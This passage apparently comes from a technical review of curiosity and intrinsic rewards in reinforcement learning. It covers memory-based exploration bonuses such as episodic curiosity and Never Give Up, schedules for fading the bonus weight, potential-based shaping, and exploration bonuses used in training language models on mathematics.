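Dubey and Griffiths tested the idea on 298 people recruited online. Participants rated 40 trivia questions for how curious they were about the answer and how confident they were of knowing it. They could then reveal any answers they liked, each of which took ten seconds, before a paid quiz on ten of the questions. One group knew that the quiz was more likely to include questions they were confident about, and the other knew that the questions would be chosen at random.

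Before hearing about the quiz, both groups were most curious about questions they were moderately confident of answering. When they then chose which answers to reveal, the first group still favoured these questions, while the second revealed fewer answers the more confident they were. This fits the theory, but each correct quiz answer paid 8 cents, so participants may have been preparing for the quiz instead of following their curiosity. Dubey and Griffiths excluded 78 people who had revealed almost none or almost all of the answers, leaving 220.

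A preference for moderate difficulty can also come from seeking only good surprises. In *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025), an agent chooses its own goals and favours those where it could do better than it currently expects. Suppose it expects to succeed 90 percent of the time at an easy goal, never at an impossible one, and 10 percent of the time at a third. The first two expectations are accurate, but it could achieve the third goal 60 percent of the time, so only that goal offers an improvement, of 50 percentage points. Once the agent has mastered that goal, it is no longer attractive and the agent moves on.

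### What people and animals seek

Experiments do not all support the same drive. The picture maze of Xu and colleagues, described earlier, favoured novelty over surprise. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Alexandr Ten and colleagues let people choose freely among four learning tasks, one of which was impossible to learn. Models that included learning progress best explained the participants' choices. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) lists other experiments that support surprise, information gain or empowerment (having many different outcomes within reach).

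According to the review by Modirshanechi and colleagues, animals usually inspect new things for longer than familiar ones, and the reaction fades after a few exposures. But some animals avoid new objects, and individuals differ considerably. The brain also seems to treat novelty and surprise differently. New odours activate dopamine neurons in mice, but in one experiment rare odours did not, even though the mice visibly reacted to them.

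The human results may differ because the tasks differ. Gruaz and colleagues argue that if curiosity evolved to serve some purpose, the best drive depends on that purpose and on the environment. In their simulations, seeking novelty worked very well in a single line of states with traps, like the maze of Xu and colleagues, but poorly in an environment with many branches. They suggest repeating Xu and colleagues' experiment in a branching maze.

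### Six rewards in generated worlds

Researchers in Lausanne and Munich ran the simulations, which compared six intrinsic rewards in computer-generated mazes. The rewards were novelty, surprise, information gain, empowerment, a mixture of surprise and varied action, and a reward for reaching rare or isolated states. Most mazes had 100 states, including four rooms of 16 states each. Some had a "sink" room that was easy to fall into, a "source" room with exits to many distant places, or a room where actions had random results.

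Gruaz and colleagues scored each agent on how many states it found, how accurate its model became, and how evenly it spread its visits. Across 135 kinds of maze, information gain was the best reward for finding states and learning an accurate model, and novelty was the best for spreading visits evenly.

The exceptions depended on layout. When many paths led into a sink, novelty seekers found new states fastest, because agents seeking surprise or information tried every action and kept falling in. A source room put novelty seekers at a disadvantage in model accuracy, because learning where all its exits led required many returns to the same room, which novelty discouraged. Surprise seekers found states quickly but tended to linger in random rooms, so their visits were uneven. Empowerment seekers did badly throughout, because they assumed that actions they hadn't yet tried in a place gave them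 little control.

An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best score on all three aims in every kind of maze, and also did very well when the agents had task rewards to collect. These agents kept exact counts and planned with a complete table of states, and Gruaz and colleagues tuned how randomly each agent acted in each case. The mixture might do less well with neural networks, which have to estimate both novelty and information gain.

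The aims also differ in how much of the environment an agent must keep visiting. An agent that visited every state once and then stayed in a small region would get a perfect score for discovery, and its model might be accurate too. It would do badly only on even visiting, which is equivalent to keeping the expected time between visits to each state short. Even visiting matters if the world changes, because an agent can't find out what has changed in a place it never revisits.

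## Rewards computed from memory

A count bonus gives an agent less and less reason to revisit a place. A designer can restore the reward by computing it from a memory that the agent regularly empties. Episodic memory holds experience from the current episode, and the agent clears it when the episode ends. Lifelong memory, such as a table of visit counts or the trained predictor in RND, persists across episodes.

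An agent can get reward when an observation doesn't match its memory, or when the observation prompts recall. If the agent recognises a share m of what it sees, the simplest reward for mismatch is 1 − m and the simplest reward for recall is m. The mismatch reward is highest for a page of random letters, and the recall reward is highest for a page the agent knows by heart.

Most proposals in machine learning reward a mismatch between what the agent observes and what its memory reconstructs or predicts. In *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*, an autoencoder compresses each image and tries to rebuild it. The novelty score is 1 minus the structural similarity between the image and its reconstruction, and the intrinsic reward is this score plus the error in predicting the next state. The autoencoder's weights act as a lifelong memory. Such weights usually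 change slowly, so an agent that sees the same image twice in an episode gets nearly the same reward both times.

### Steps from anything in memory

The reward can change much faster if the agent stores individual observations. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, gave an agent an episodic memory and rewarded it for observations that take many steps to reach from anything in that memory. They measured distance in steps because a room looks different from every angle, so the agent rarely sees exactly the same thing twice.

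The agent doesn't have a map from which to count the steps, so a neural network estimates whether two observations are close. It trains on pairs from the agent's own experience. Pairs at most five steps apart are examples of "near", and pairs separated by a clearly larger gap are examples of "far". The network then gives any two observations a score between 0 (far) and 1 (near). At each step, the agent does the following:

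1. It compares its current observation with every entry in memory.
2. It takes the 90th percentile of the scores as the overall similarity, C. The highest score would be the natural choice, but then a single mistake by the network could cancel the reward.
3. It receives a · (0.5 − C) as its intrinsic reward, where a sets the scale.
4. It stores the observation if the reward is above a threshold, which was zero in the maze experiments.

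Without the last condition, the previous observation would always be in memory, and the current one would be a single step away from it.

A similarity of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.4a, while a similarity of 0.9 gives −0.4a. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) point out in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent running in circles therefore loses reward once its first lap is in memory. Where episodes could vary in length, Savinov and colleagues used 1 − C instead of 0.5 − C to keep the reward from going negative. Negative rewards could give the agent a reason to end the episode early.

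The memory holds 200 entries in the maze experiments. Once it is full, each new entry replaces a randomly chosen old one. An entry survives each replacement with probability 199/200, so it has a 50 percent chance of surviving 138 replacements and a 10 percent chance of surviving about 460. If the agent always deleted the oldest entry instead, every entry would survive 199 replacements and disappear at the 200th. Random replacement leaves the memory with more new entries than old ones, but some old ones remain.

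Using the 90th percentile makes the agent forget sooner than these numbers suggest. If every score were 0 or 1, a place would count as familiar only if a full memory held about 20 entries near it. Losing one or two of them could make the place count as new again mid-episode. Real scores are less clear-cut, and memory size made little difference in the experiments. With 100, 200, 350 or 500 entries, the agent's coverage of a maze stayed between 447 and 475 on the scale below.

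Savinov and colleagues tested the method in randomly generated three-dimensional mazes, with 30 runs for each agent. In two tasks, the agent received 10 points each time it reached the goal and then started again somewhere else. In the third, it received no task reward, and the score measured how much of the maze it covered.

| Agent | Distant goal | Goal behind doors | Coverage without task reward |
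|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 8.6 | 1.5 | 191 |
| Intrinsic curiosity module | 11.2 | 2.7 | 72 |
| Episodic curiosity, network trained beforehand | 24.7 | 8.5 | 475 |
| Episodic curiosity, network trained during the task | 40.5 | 19.8 | 472 |
| Bonus for new grid cells, using the true position | 54.3 | 29.4 | 796 |

The agent with the curiosity module covered less of the maze than the agent with no bonus because it learned to fire a gadget at the walls, which produced images the module couldn't predict. Removing the gadget barely helped. The agent then tended to stay close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most. Firing brings little reward under episodic curiosity, since the view after a shot is only one step from the view before it. The last row shows how much an exact memory of places could still add.

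A television with a fixed set of channels should also stop attracting the agent, because every show ends up in memory even if the order stays random. To test this, Savinov and colleagues covered a quarter of the agent's view with random pictures or static. In an easier version of the goal task, the better episodic agent's score fell from 41.6 to between 18.5 and 28.2, depending on the type of noise. The score of the agent with no bonus also fell, from 27.0 to between 8.5 and 11.6. That agent had no bonus drawing it to the screen, so much of the drop probably came from the disturbed view.

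### Starting fresh every episode

Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, combined episodic and lifelong memory. Their agent turns each observation x into a list of features, using an inverse model like the one in the intrinsic curiosity module, and adds the list to an episodic memory. It then finds the nearest neighbours of x in the memory and computes

r_episodic = 1/(√(Σ K(x, xᵢ)) + 0.001)

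K(x, xᵢ) = 0.001/(d²/d_m² + 0.001)

where the sum runs over the neighbours xᵢ, d is the distance from x to a neighbour, and d_m² is a running average of the squared distance to the farthest of the neighbours. K is 1 for an exact repeat and about 0.001 for a neighbour at the typical distance. The sum is therefore a pseudo-count, and the episodic reward is close to the count bonus 1/√N.

Suppose the agent compares each observation with ten neighbours. If all ten are at the typical distance, the reward is about 9.9. If one is at a tenth of that distance, the reward falls to 3.2. If one matches the observation exactly, the reward is 1.0, and if four do, it is 0.5.

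Lifelong memory enters as a factor:

r_intrinsic = r_episodic · min(max(α, 1), 5)

α = 1 + (RND error − its average)/its standard deviation

An observation with an average RND error has a factor of 1, and one with an error two standard deviations above average has a factor of 3. The factor can't exceed 5, which limits how much the agent favours places it has never seen. It also can't fall below 1, so even a place the agent has visited thousands of times keeps its full episodic reward.

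The episodic reward returns because the agent begins every episode with an empty memory. In the twenty-room maze, an agent with exact counts would receive a reward of 1 the first time it entered each room in an episode. If it knew the way to room 12, it would have a reason to walk there every episode and could then try a door it had never used. Under a lifelong count, the reward for the rooms along the way would shrink with each trip. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues object that this discourages an agent from returning to a familiar place even if there is still something to learn beyond it.

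By the earlier bound, a count bonus totals at most 2√(ST) over T steps among S states. Over E episodes of T steps each, a lifelong count therefore gives at most 2√(SET). A count that restarts each episode can give up to E · 2√(ST), a limit √E times as high. After 10,000 episodes, this limit is 100 times as high, and the restarting count's average reward per step is no lower than in the first episode.

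A reward that never fades would keep interfering with the task, so the full agent learns 32 policies in one network, each with its own bonus weight β from 0 to 0.3. The policy with β = 0 is trained only on the task reward, and the agent can switch to it at any time without relearning its values. In the table-tennis game Pong, an agent with a single exploratory policy scored −9.4, while the full agent scored 19.6, close to the maximum of 21.

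The choice of features matters as much as the memory. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built a maze with no task reward, where the walls changed colour at random on every step. The episode ended if the agent walked into a wall. With features from the inverse model, the agent followed each branch as far as it could, then backtracked, often for dozens of steps, to reach an unexplored part. With random features, it learned to avoid the walls but could collect intrinsic reward by moving back and forth between two positions, because the changing colours made each visit look new.

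How much each kind of memory helped varied between Atari games. All the agents in the table used similar learning algorithms and trained for 35 billion frames, about 17 times as many as in most of the original RND experiments.

| Game | Lifelong only (RND) | Episodic only | Both, one policy | Both, 32 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 10,400 | 3,000 | 8,700 | 10,400 |
| Pitfall! | −0.5 | 15,200 | 9,400 | 8,400 |
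| Private Eye | 19,500 | 40,600 | 60,600 | 100,000 |

In the jungle game Pitfall!, earlier agents without demonstrations or hand-made features had never scored above zero. The full agent visited 46 rooms per episode on average. It crossed 14 rooms before receiving its first task reward. Lifelong memory seems to have hindered the agent in this game. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest that RND treats new rooms as familiar because many rooms look alike, and that a running timer on the screen makes old rooms look new. But each average comes from only three runs, and results for the agent with only episodic memory varied widely between runs.

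In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, the full agent did no better than RND with a similar learning algorithm. Across all 57 Atari games, its median score was about 1,350 percent of the human score. R2D2, the algorithm it was based on, reached 1,921 percent without any intrinsic reward. Episodic reward therefore helped most in a few games where exploration was hard, and it lowered scores in others.

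### Surprises the agent has had before

Memory can store prediction errors instead of observations. The usual reward is the size of an error, but two errors of the same size can be quite different. For example, the squared error for the coin that trapped the agent earlier never falls, but the error is always either +0.5 or −0.5. An agent that remembers both values has nothing new to store after the first few flips.

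Le, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Surprise*, reward an agent for prediction errors that it can't reconstruct from memory. An existing method such as RND makes a prediction, and the error u is the full list of differences between the prediction and the outcome. The agent compares u with up to 128 earlier errors from the same episode and combines the similar ones into a list that should resemble u. An autoencoder then receives both lists, q, and tries to reproduce them:

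r_intrinsic = ‖W(q) − q‖

where W(q) is the autoencoder's output. The autoencoder learns slowly and keeps what it learns across episodes. The episodic store changes at once, so that a repeated surprise can lose value within an episode. It drops its oldest entry when full and starts each episode empty. In a grid world with moving obstacles, agents with only one of the two memories showed little sign of learning.

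In another grid world, where the agent had to find a key and open a door, the views looked so similar that an autoencoder's errors were about the same size everywhere. An agent rewarded for the size of these errors scored 1.4 out of 100. With a surprise memory that distinguished the errors' patterns, it scored 91.2. The memory also raised RND's score on this task from 48.3 to 79.3, but it didn't help the intrinsic curiosity module, which scored 5.9 without the memory and 4.7 with it.

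White noise is harder to handle than a coin because its errors never repeat. The autoencoder can reduce the reward only by learning to copy errors it has never seen, and Le and colleagues suggest that it partly does so. They tested this in a three-dimensional maze where the agent could display fresh static at any time. Noise still gave a higher reward than walls or the goal, with or without the memory, but the memory made the difference smaller. With the memory, the agent's success rate was about 0.9, roughly 25 percent higher than with RND alone. An agent with no intrinsic reward reached 0.85, so even the improved curiosity helped only a little in this maze.

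Curiosity also tended to lower scores in a grid world with lava, where surprising places could kill the agent. The agent scored 78.0 without an intrinsic reward and 25.0 with RND. Adding surprise memory to RND raised the score to 71.1, still below the score without an intrinsic reward. Surprise memory combined with the intrinsic curiosity module did better, at 84.6.

The results on Atari were more favourable. After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, RND scored 2,475 on its own and 5,187 with the memory. In Freeway, RND scored 22.2 with or without it.

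### Reward for a successful match

Kazuma Nagashima, Junya Morita and Yugo Takeuchi took the opposite approach and rewarded simulated people for using their memory successfully. They used ACT-R, a framework for simulating human cognition that separates facts from rules. A fact might be that a path connects cell 16 of a maze to cell 1. A rule can contain variables, as in "if the current cell is X, recall a path from X". Pattern matching means finding a fact that fits the rule and filling in the variables.

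In Nagashima, Morita and Takeuchi, in *Modeling Intrinsic Motivation in ACT-R*, the link to curiosity comes from the game designer Raph Koster, who describes fun as discovering patterns. The simulated person plays a maze in rounds and decides before each one whether to continue or stop. Each option has a utility, which starts at 10 for continuing and 5 for stopping. The higher one usually wins, with some randomness. When a reward R arrives, the utility U of each rule used since the last reward changes to

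U + a(R − U)

where a is the learning rate. A successful match gives a positive reward, and the end of a round gives a reward of 0.

If the learning rate is 0.2 and there are no more successful matches, the utility of continuing falls from 10 to 8, 6.4, 5.12 and 4.10, so after four rounds it is lower than the utility of stopping. Because U moves toward R, a reward of 2 for each match would also eventually bring the utility of continuing below 5, even if matches never ran out.

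Matches run out because ACT-R turns repeated recall into habit. When the agent often recalls and then follows the path from cell 16 to cell 1, a process called production compilation merges the rules for these two steps into "if the current cell is 16, go to cell 1". The merged rule has no variables and needs no recall, so it gives no reward, and the agent gets bored with the path.

This boredom comes partly from a change to ACT-R's code. In the standard software, a merged rule inherits the reward of the original rules. *Intrinsic motivation in cognitive architecture* (2024) changes the code so that merged rules lose that reward. The simulations therefore show the effects of a deliberate choice to make habits unrewarding.

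The 2024 simulations used thirty mazes in three sizes, and three levels of thinking. The table shows the results as the reward for each match rose from 2 to 18.

| Level of thinking | How the agent chooses a path | Success in reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Recalls any path from the current cell | Fell |
| Middle | Tracks searched directions and backtracks from dead ends | Stayed about the same |
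| Highest | Also remembers routes that led to the goal | Rose |

A larger reward kept all three agents at the task for longer, but only the agent that remembered successful routes used the extra time to get better at reaching the goal. The agent at the lowest level often moved around a small area far from the goal, and the reward reinforced these movements. An agent with the intrinsic curiosity module behaved similarly when the researchers increased its curiosity. The agents stayed interested in larger mazes for longer because they had more paths to recall before recall became habitual.

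*Curiosity as Pattern Matching*, by Nagashima, Morita and Takeuchi, describes an earlier version with somewhat different results. The number of rounds played correlated strongly with the reward at the highest and middle levels (0.94 and 0.97) but less so at the lowest (0.67). At the lowest level, the number of rounds rose until the reward reached about 14 and then fell. This inverted U did not reappear in 2024, when the agents received reward for every match instead of only for matches that found a path, so it may depend on the details of the reward.

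The agents in these studies explore a map already in their memory. If a path is missing from it, recall fails and they get no reward, so they have no reason to look for corridors they don't know about. The 2024 paper acknowledges that the model leaves out sensory curiosity, the drive to take in new information, and so can't explain where the facts come from.

The studies also do not show that people get bored for this reason, because the researchers have not yet compared the model's motivation with human data. When people watched recordings of the agents, they rated the lowest-level agent as the most curious, although curiosity helped it least. The latest paper, Nagashima and Morita's *A Computational Analysis of the Behavior of an ACT-R–Based Curiosity Model* (July 2026), again analyzes simulations. In the agents that used knowledge, stronger curiosity affected performance by prolonging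 exploration and producing more new knowledge.

### Surprise multiplied by recall

A reward could also require both surprise and the use of memory. In *ML and Deep Learning to automatically create AGI?*, a thread on the forum of the brain-theory company Numenta, one user asked for a balance between new input and perfectly predictable input. Another user, Bitking (2019), proposed a reward that grows in proportion to both surprise and how much memory the agent uses in recall, along with programmed forgetting to keep the agent in a fixed territory. Bitking called the idea "half-baked" and gave no formula, and no test of it is known.

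One way to make it precise is to use the recognised share m for recall and the rest, 1 − m, for surprise. If the reward is proportional to both, it is their product:

r_intrinsic = m(1 − m)

The reward m(1 − m) has slope 1 − 2m, which is zero at m = 0.5, so it peaks at 0.25 when the agent recognises half of what it sees. It is 0.09 at 10 or 90 percent, and zero if the agent recognises everything or nothing. Adding m and 1 − m instead of multiplying them would always give 1, so the agent would have no preference.

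The peak at exactly one half comes from this formula, not from the forum post. A different formula, m²(1 − m), gives recall more influence and peaks at two-thirds.

When the reward is the product m(1 − m), where m is the share of a scene the agent recognises, a place can become more attractive as the agent learns about it. Suppose the agent recognises 10 percent of a scene on its first visit, and each visit removes a tenth of the unrecognised share. Its reward is 0.09 on the first visit, about 0.25 on the seventh, and about 0.09 again on the 22nd. A pure mismatch reward of 1 − m would start at 0.9 and fall with each visit.

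An agent rewarded by this formula avoids pure noise, but it can get stuck looking at a mix of noise and familiar things. If it faces a screen of static in a room it knows well, it can turn until the static fills half of its view. It then recognises half of what it sees and collects the highest possible reward at every step, however long it stays. A reward for learning progress would not have this problem, because the agent learns nothing from the static.

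The formula also misses surprises made entirely of familiar things. When Xu and colleagues swapped two well-known pictures in their maze, participants could recognise each picture completely, so m = 1 and the formula gives no reward. But the pictures were surprising because they were in the wrong place, and they also engaged memory, so by Bitking's description they should give a high reward. A more faithful formula would measure surprise separately, as the error in predicting what comes next, and multiply it by the amount of memory the agent used.

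The table compares the proposals for an agent facing pure noise, a familiar scene and a variation on a familiar scene.

| Reward | Pure noise | Familiar scene | Variation on a familiar scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic curiosity | Low if the network learns that noise is one step away | Zero or negative once in memory, high again next episode | High only if it takes many steps to reach |
| Never Give Up | Low if the features leave the noise out | Falls with each repeat, returns next episode | Between a repeat and a new scene |
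| Surprise memory | High, but lower than with RND in the static test | Low | High if the prediction error has a new pattern |
| ACT-R curiosity | None, because no fact matches | Positive until recall becomes habit | Positive if a rule matches a different fact |
| m(1 − m) | 0 | 0 | Up to 0.25 |

ACT-R curiosity and m(1 − m) give no reward for pure noise, because noise matches nothing in memory and so has m = 0. This also limits exploration, since a completely new scene that the agent could easily learn has m = 0 too and gives no reward. The inverted U that Dubey and Griffiths derived has the same problem, which a small mismatch bonus or an occasional random move could fix.

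## Fading or capping the exploration reward

A memory-based exploration bonus falls when the agent's record makes a place familiar. A designer can also limit exploration without changing that record by adjusting how much the bonus counts, usually by shrinking its weight β during training. Other methods tie the weight to the task, keep the bonus away from the policy that does the task, or choose a bonus that can't change which behaviour is best in the end.

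### Shrinking the weight on a timetable

A fixed schedule depends only on how long the agent has trained. Suppose β falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a million steps. In the earlier example, an agent that knows the way through the twenty-room maze prefers flipping the coin as long as β is above 0.2, so it will go back to the maze after 800,000 steps. An agent that hasn't found the goal by then keeps flipping until β reaches zero, and after that it has no reward to follow.

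A schedule can also cap the total bonus in an endless world, which a count bonus can't do. If β shrinks by 0.1 percent per step, an agent that enters a new room at every step collects at most 1,000 times the initial β. A steady task reward will eventually outweigh the remaining bonus. Without a task reward, the agent still prefers to enter new rooms, however small β gets.

The starting weight can matter a great deal. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) used a fixed weight of 0.03. When the weight was raised to 0.1, both network designs in the test collapsed. Small bonuses could still be useful. In tasks with a penalty, agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, while agents with one reached it within the first few thousand. One of the bonuses was only 0.3 times the size of the penalty.

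Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, compared schedules for an exploration bonus while training a small language model on mathematics. The bonus rewarded answers to which the model assigned low probability. The researchers averaged scores over four tests.

| Bonus weight during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
| Linear decline | 48.7 |
| Cosine decline | 49.7 |
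| High at first, then abruptly removed | 50.6 |

With a constant weight, the model's behaviour kept fluctuating and training did not settle. Dai and colleagues think the linear and cosine schedules weakened the bonus too soon. However, the differences in average score are small. Two of the four tests are 30-question exams, so reliably solving one more question on either exam raises the average by 0.8 points.

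No schedule can reverse an irreversible early choice. In the alarm machine of Viteri and colleagues, for example, if a high initial β leads the agent to choose play, removing the bonus later won't let it inspect.

### Tying the weight to the task

A designer can make β depend on the agent's results instead of on training time. For example, β could be the starting weight multiplied by the share of recent episodes that failed. If the agent succeeded in 80 percent of those episodes, β would be a fifth of the starting weight.

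This rule can fade the bonus too early if a lesser outcome is counted as success. In a grid with a large reward in one corner and smaller ones in two others, an agent that always reaches a small reward might record no failures and stop looking for the large one. The rule can also keep the bonus at full weight forever if the agent gets stuck at the coin and never succeeds.

Constrained optimisation sets a floor for the task reward and lets the agent collect as much intrinsic reward as it can while staying above the floor. The agent maximizes

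r_intrinsic + μ · (r_task − floor)

where μ rises while the agent earns less than the floor and falls while it earns more. This is the usual sum with β equal to 1/μ, except that the weight now adjusts itself.

With a fixed weight on the exploration reward, the agent either ignores the coin or flips it on every move. If it must instead earn at least 0.04 per move, and the most it can earn is 0.05, it can spend one episode in five on the coin.

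The floor is hard to choose. A floor at 100 percent of the best known result prevents the agent from trying a route that might be better. With a low floor, the agent permanently gives up task reward, even when there is nothing left to discover. Before the agent has found any task reward, its best known result is zero, so the floor doesn't restrict it.

### A separate policy for exploring

If one policy explores and another learns the task, the bonus can stay high without distorting the task policy's values. Never Give Up partly separates the two by training one network to learn several policies that weight the bonus differently. Rezan (2025), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation in Intrinsic Motivation Methods*, tested full separation in five small environments. The agent learned two tables of action values from its own experience, one that included the intrinsic reward and one that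 used only the task reward.

Agents with two tables consistently learned better policies than agents with one and were less sensitive to the bonus weight. Because the agents used tables instead of neural networks, Rezan could attribute the improvement to the separation more confidently than was possible in earlier work.

Using separate policies for exploration and the task makes the timing of the fade less important, but someone still has to decide when the exploring policy should stop acting. Stopping too early leaves the task policy without data on the best route, while stopping too late wastes moves after the task policy is already good. The exploring policy still has to learn from a reward that keeps changing.

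### A moving target

A room that gave an exploration bonus of 1 yesterday may give 0.1 today, although nothing in the room has changed. If the agent observes only the room, the same situation seems to bring different rewards at different times. Its value estimates then include bonuses it has already used up, and by the time it corrects them, the bonuses have changed again.

An agent starts each episode in the middle of three rooms in a row and gets a reward of 1 for its first visit to each end room. It should go left, come back, and then go right. If its input is only the room number, it can't tell its first time in the middle from its second. An agent that always goes left from the middle gets a total of 1. One that chooses at random there averages 1.5 over the first three moves. An agent that can see its visit counts gets 2 every time.

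Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, therefore add the counts to the agent's input. The bonus is then a fixed function of what the agent observes. The counts still change, but the agent can learn how they change, because each step simply adds one to the count of the room it enters.

In a maze where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated actions, three learning algorithms performed almost perfectly only when the agent could see the counts. One of these algorithms had its own memory and could in principle have learned to count, but it also did better when given the counts.

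Creus Castanyer and colleagues also compared this method with separate policies in the deep sea task described earlier. Neither method is reliably better, and the scores varied widely. With the learning algorithm DQN, the agent that saw its counts scored 0.42 on a 30-by-30 grid, while separate policies scored 0.10. On a 14-by-14 grid, separate policies scored 0.95 and the agent that saw its counts scored 0.78. With another algorithm, PPO, on a 24-by-24 grid, separate policies scored 0.63 and the agent that saw its counts scored 0.07.

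Adding the counts makes the input larger, so in big worlds the agent needs a summary instead, such as a matrix recording which kinds of observation it has met in the episode. In mazes whose layout and appearance changed every episode, an existing method called E3B consistently reached the goal only when given a summary of this kind.

### When the reward runs out early

The bonus can also disappear before the agent has explored much, even if β never changes. This happens easily when the agent sees only part of its state. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a long corridor with alternating blue and white tiles that ends in a run of blue ones. The agent sees only the tile it stands on. RND rewards unfamiliar observations, but the only two here soon become familiar. The unusual ending brings almost no reward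 because its tiles look like the earlier blue ones. Raising β wouldn't help, since the bonus it multiplies is almost zero.

Their remedy is to have the agent predict a sum over future observations:

v = E[z₀ + γ_z z₁ + γ_z² z₂ + …]

Here z₀ is a number computed from the current observation by a network with fixed random weights, and z₁, z₂ and so on come from later observations. The discount factor γ_z sets how far into the future the prediction extends. If γ_z is zero, only the current observation counts and the prediction task is the same as in RND.

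Suppose a blue tile gives 1, a white tile gives 0, and γ_z is 0.6. In the alternating part of the corridor, the discounted sum from a blue tile is 1 + 0.36 + 0.13 + …, which is about 1.56. In a long run of blue tiles, it approaches 2.5. An agent that has learned to predict 1.56 will therefore make an error near the end, even though the tile under it looks familiar.

Predicting the future brings back the problem of noise, because the future may depend on chance. Ramesh and colleagues train several predictors and multiply their average squared error by how much their predictions differ. If the predictors have all learned the same average for a noisy future, their predictions differ very little and the reward nearly disappears.

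They tested the method on a lock with 100 columns. In each column, one of ten actions is correct and carries a penalty of 0.01, while the other nine carry no penalty but lead permanently to a dead row. Getting through the whole lock earns a reward of 10. A random player would succeed with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. After 20 million frames, the new method had completed the lock in all ten runs, while RND had reached column 46 on average and column 58 at best.

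The lock suits the new method well because the future in the dead row is easy to predict, so a wrong action soon stops bringing intrinsic reward. But with γ_z at 0.6, a difference that appears ten steps later is weighted at only 0.6 percent of its size, so the agent gets no useful signal about consequences much further away.

### Bonuses as changes in knowledge

A designer can choose a bonus that does little harm if it stays, instead of deciding when to remove it. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) sets out conditions for this. It treats the agent's whole history as part of its state, so learning something changes the agent's state, just as moving does.

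The value of such a state has two parts. The value of information is how much more task reward the agent can expect because of what it has learned. The value of opportunity is what its position would be worth if it had learned nothing. A bonus misleads the agent when it matches neither. The noisy television, for example, has no value of information if nothing on it helps the agent earn more task reward.

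Lidayan and colleagues extend an older result about rewards for physical progress. They give every history h a score φ(h), called a potential, and pay the agent for changes in it:

r_intrinsic = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

In the discounted sum of these rewards, the potentials from consecutive steps cancel. If φ is bounded and the agent runs forever, the total is −φ(h₀), where h₀ is the empty history at the start. The agent can't change this total, so a learning program that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it. Lidayan and colleagues prove that only bonuses of this form guarantee this in every problem.

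That guarantee covers agents that plan for their own learning. Most agents instead learn a policy suited to the bonuses they currently receive. For these agents, the potential must also be bounded and must never decrease during training. The best policy for the combined reward then eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task.

The proof depends on the potential eventually reaching a maximum. For example, if only one of 100 levers gives a task reward and φ is the number of different levers the agent has tried, φ can rise only 100 times. With γ = 0.9, an agent that has tried k levers gets an exploration reward of 0.9 − 0.1k for trying a new one and −0.1k for repeating an old one, so new levers have an advantage of 0.9. Once the agent has tried all 100, every lever gives an exploration reward of −10. Because this reward is the same for every lever, only the task reward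 can affect which one the agent chooses.

In an experiment with this set-up, the bonus made agents try more levers, and they still learned to pull the correct one every time. Agents rewarded for varying their last ten pulls kept switching between the correct lever and others, because switching continued to earn them the bonus.

A second test used Mountain Car, where the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Agents rewarded for their distance from the bottom learned to avoid the goal and collect more of this reward. Rewarding changes in the current distance removed that incentive but didn't help them learn, possibly because the agent lost reward whenever the car rolled back. The best version used a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached during training. This record can't exceed the width of the valley, and rolling back doesn't reduce it. Agents with this bonus reached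 the goal sooner and didn't learn to avoid it.

Many familiar bonuses need changes before the guarantee applies to them. Prediction error can rise as well as fall, so Lidayan and colleagues suggest instead using the world model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples. Watching a television can't raise that accuracy forever. The running total of a 1/√N bonus has no upper limit, whereas the number of distinct states visited is limited in a finite world. The guarantee fails in an infinite world because the number of distinct states visited is also unbounded there.

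The result also applies only to the end point of training. It doesn't establish how long the bonus will distort behaviour or whether the agent will find the best policy.

### Exploration bonuses for language models

Developers often train language models to reason by having them solve problems whose answers a program can check. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that only the final answer earns a reward, so the steps leading to it get no direct feedback. Training tends to make a model's solutions more alike, so a bonus for unusual ones might help it find better methods.

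Counting solutions is difficult because the same text rarely appears twice. Dai and colleagues first tried grouping solutions by converting each one to a short code, but most ended up in the same few groups. They therefore based the bonus on the average of −log p over the words or word fragments in the answer, where p is the probability the model gave each one. Their method caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the task reward. If the fraction is a quarter, a wrong answer worth −1 can rise to −0.75 at most, so it always scores below a correct one. With the best schedule, the bonus raised the average score from 48.2 to 50.6.

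*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates counts with random coin flips. At each point in a solution, the method draws 20 random values of +1 or −1 and trains a network to predict them. The network's best prediction is the average of the draws it has seen for similar text. The square of an average of N flips is 1/N on average, so the count can be estimated from the size of the network's output. The square root of 1/N gives the usual bonus of 1/√N.

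They added this bonus to two training methods, GRPO and DAPO, and tested a model on six sets of mathematics problems. The average share of correct answers rose from 40.5 to 42.2 percent with GRPO and from 42.2 to 44.9 percent with DAPO. On one exam with only 30 problems, the original model solved 16 (53.3 percent) at least once in 256 tries. Ordinary GRPO training lowered this to 15 (50.0 percent), while training with the bonus raised it to 18 (60.0 percent).

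Zhang and colleagues also cap the bonus. GRPO computes each answer's advantage over the average for a group of answers to the same question, and the bonus can change that advantage only by a fixed percentage. If every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so the bonus has no effect. The bonus can therefore spread training across different successful methods, but it gives no direct help with a question that the model has never solved.

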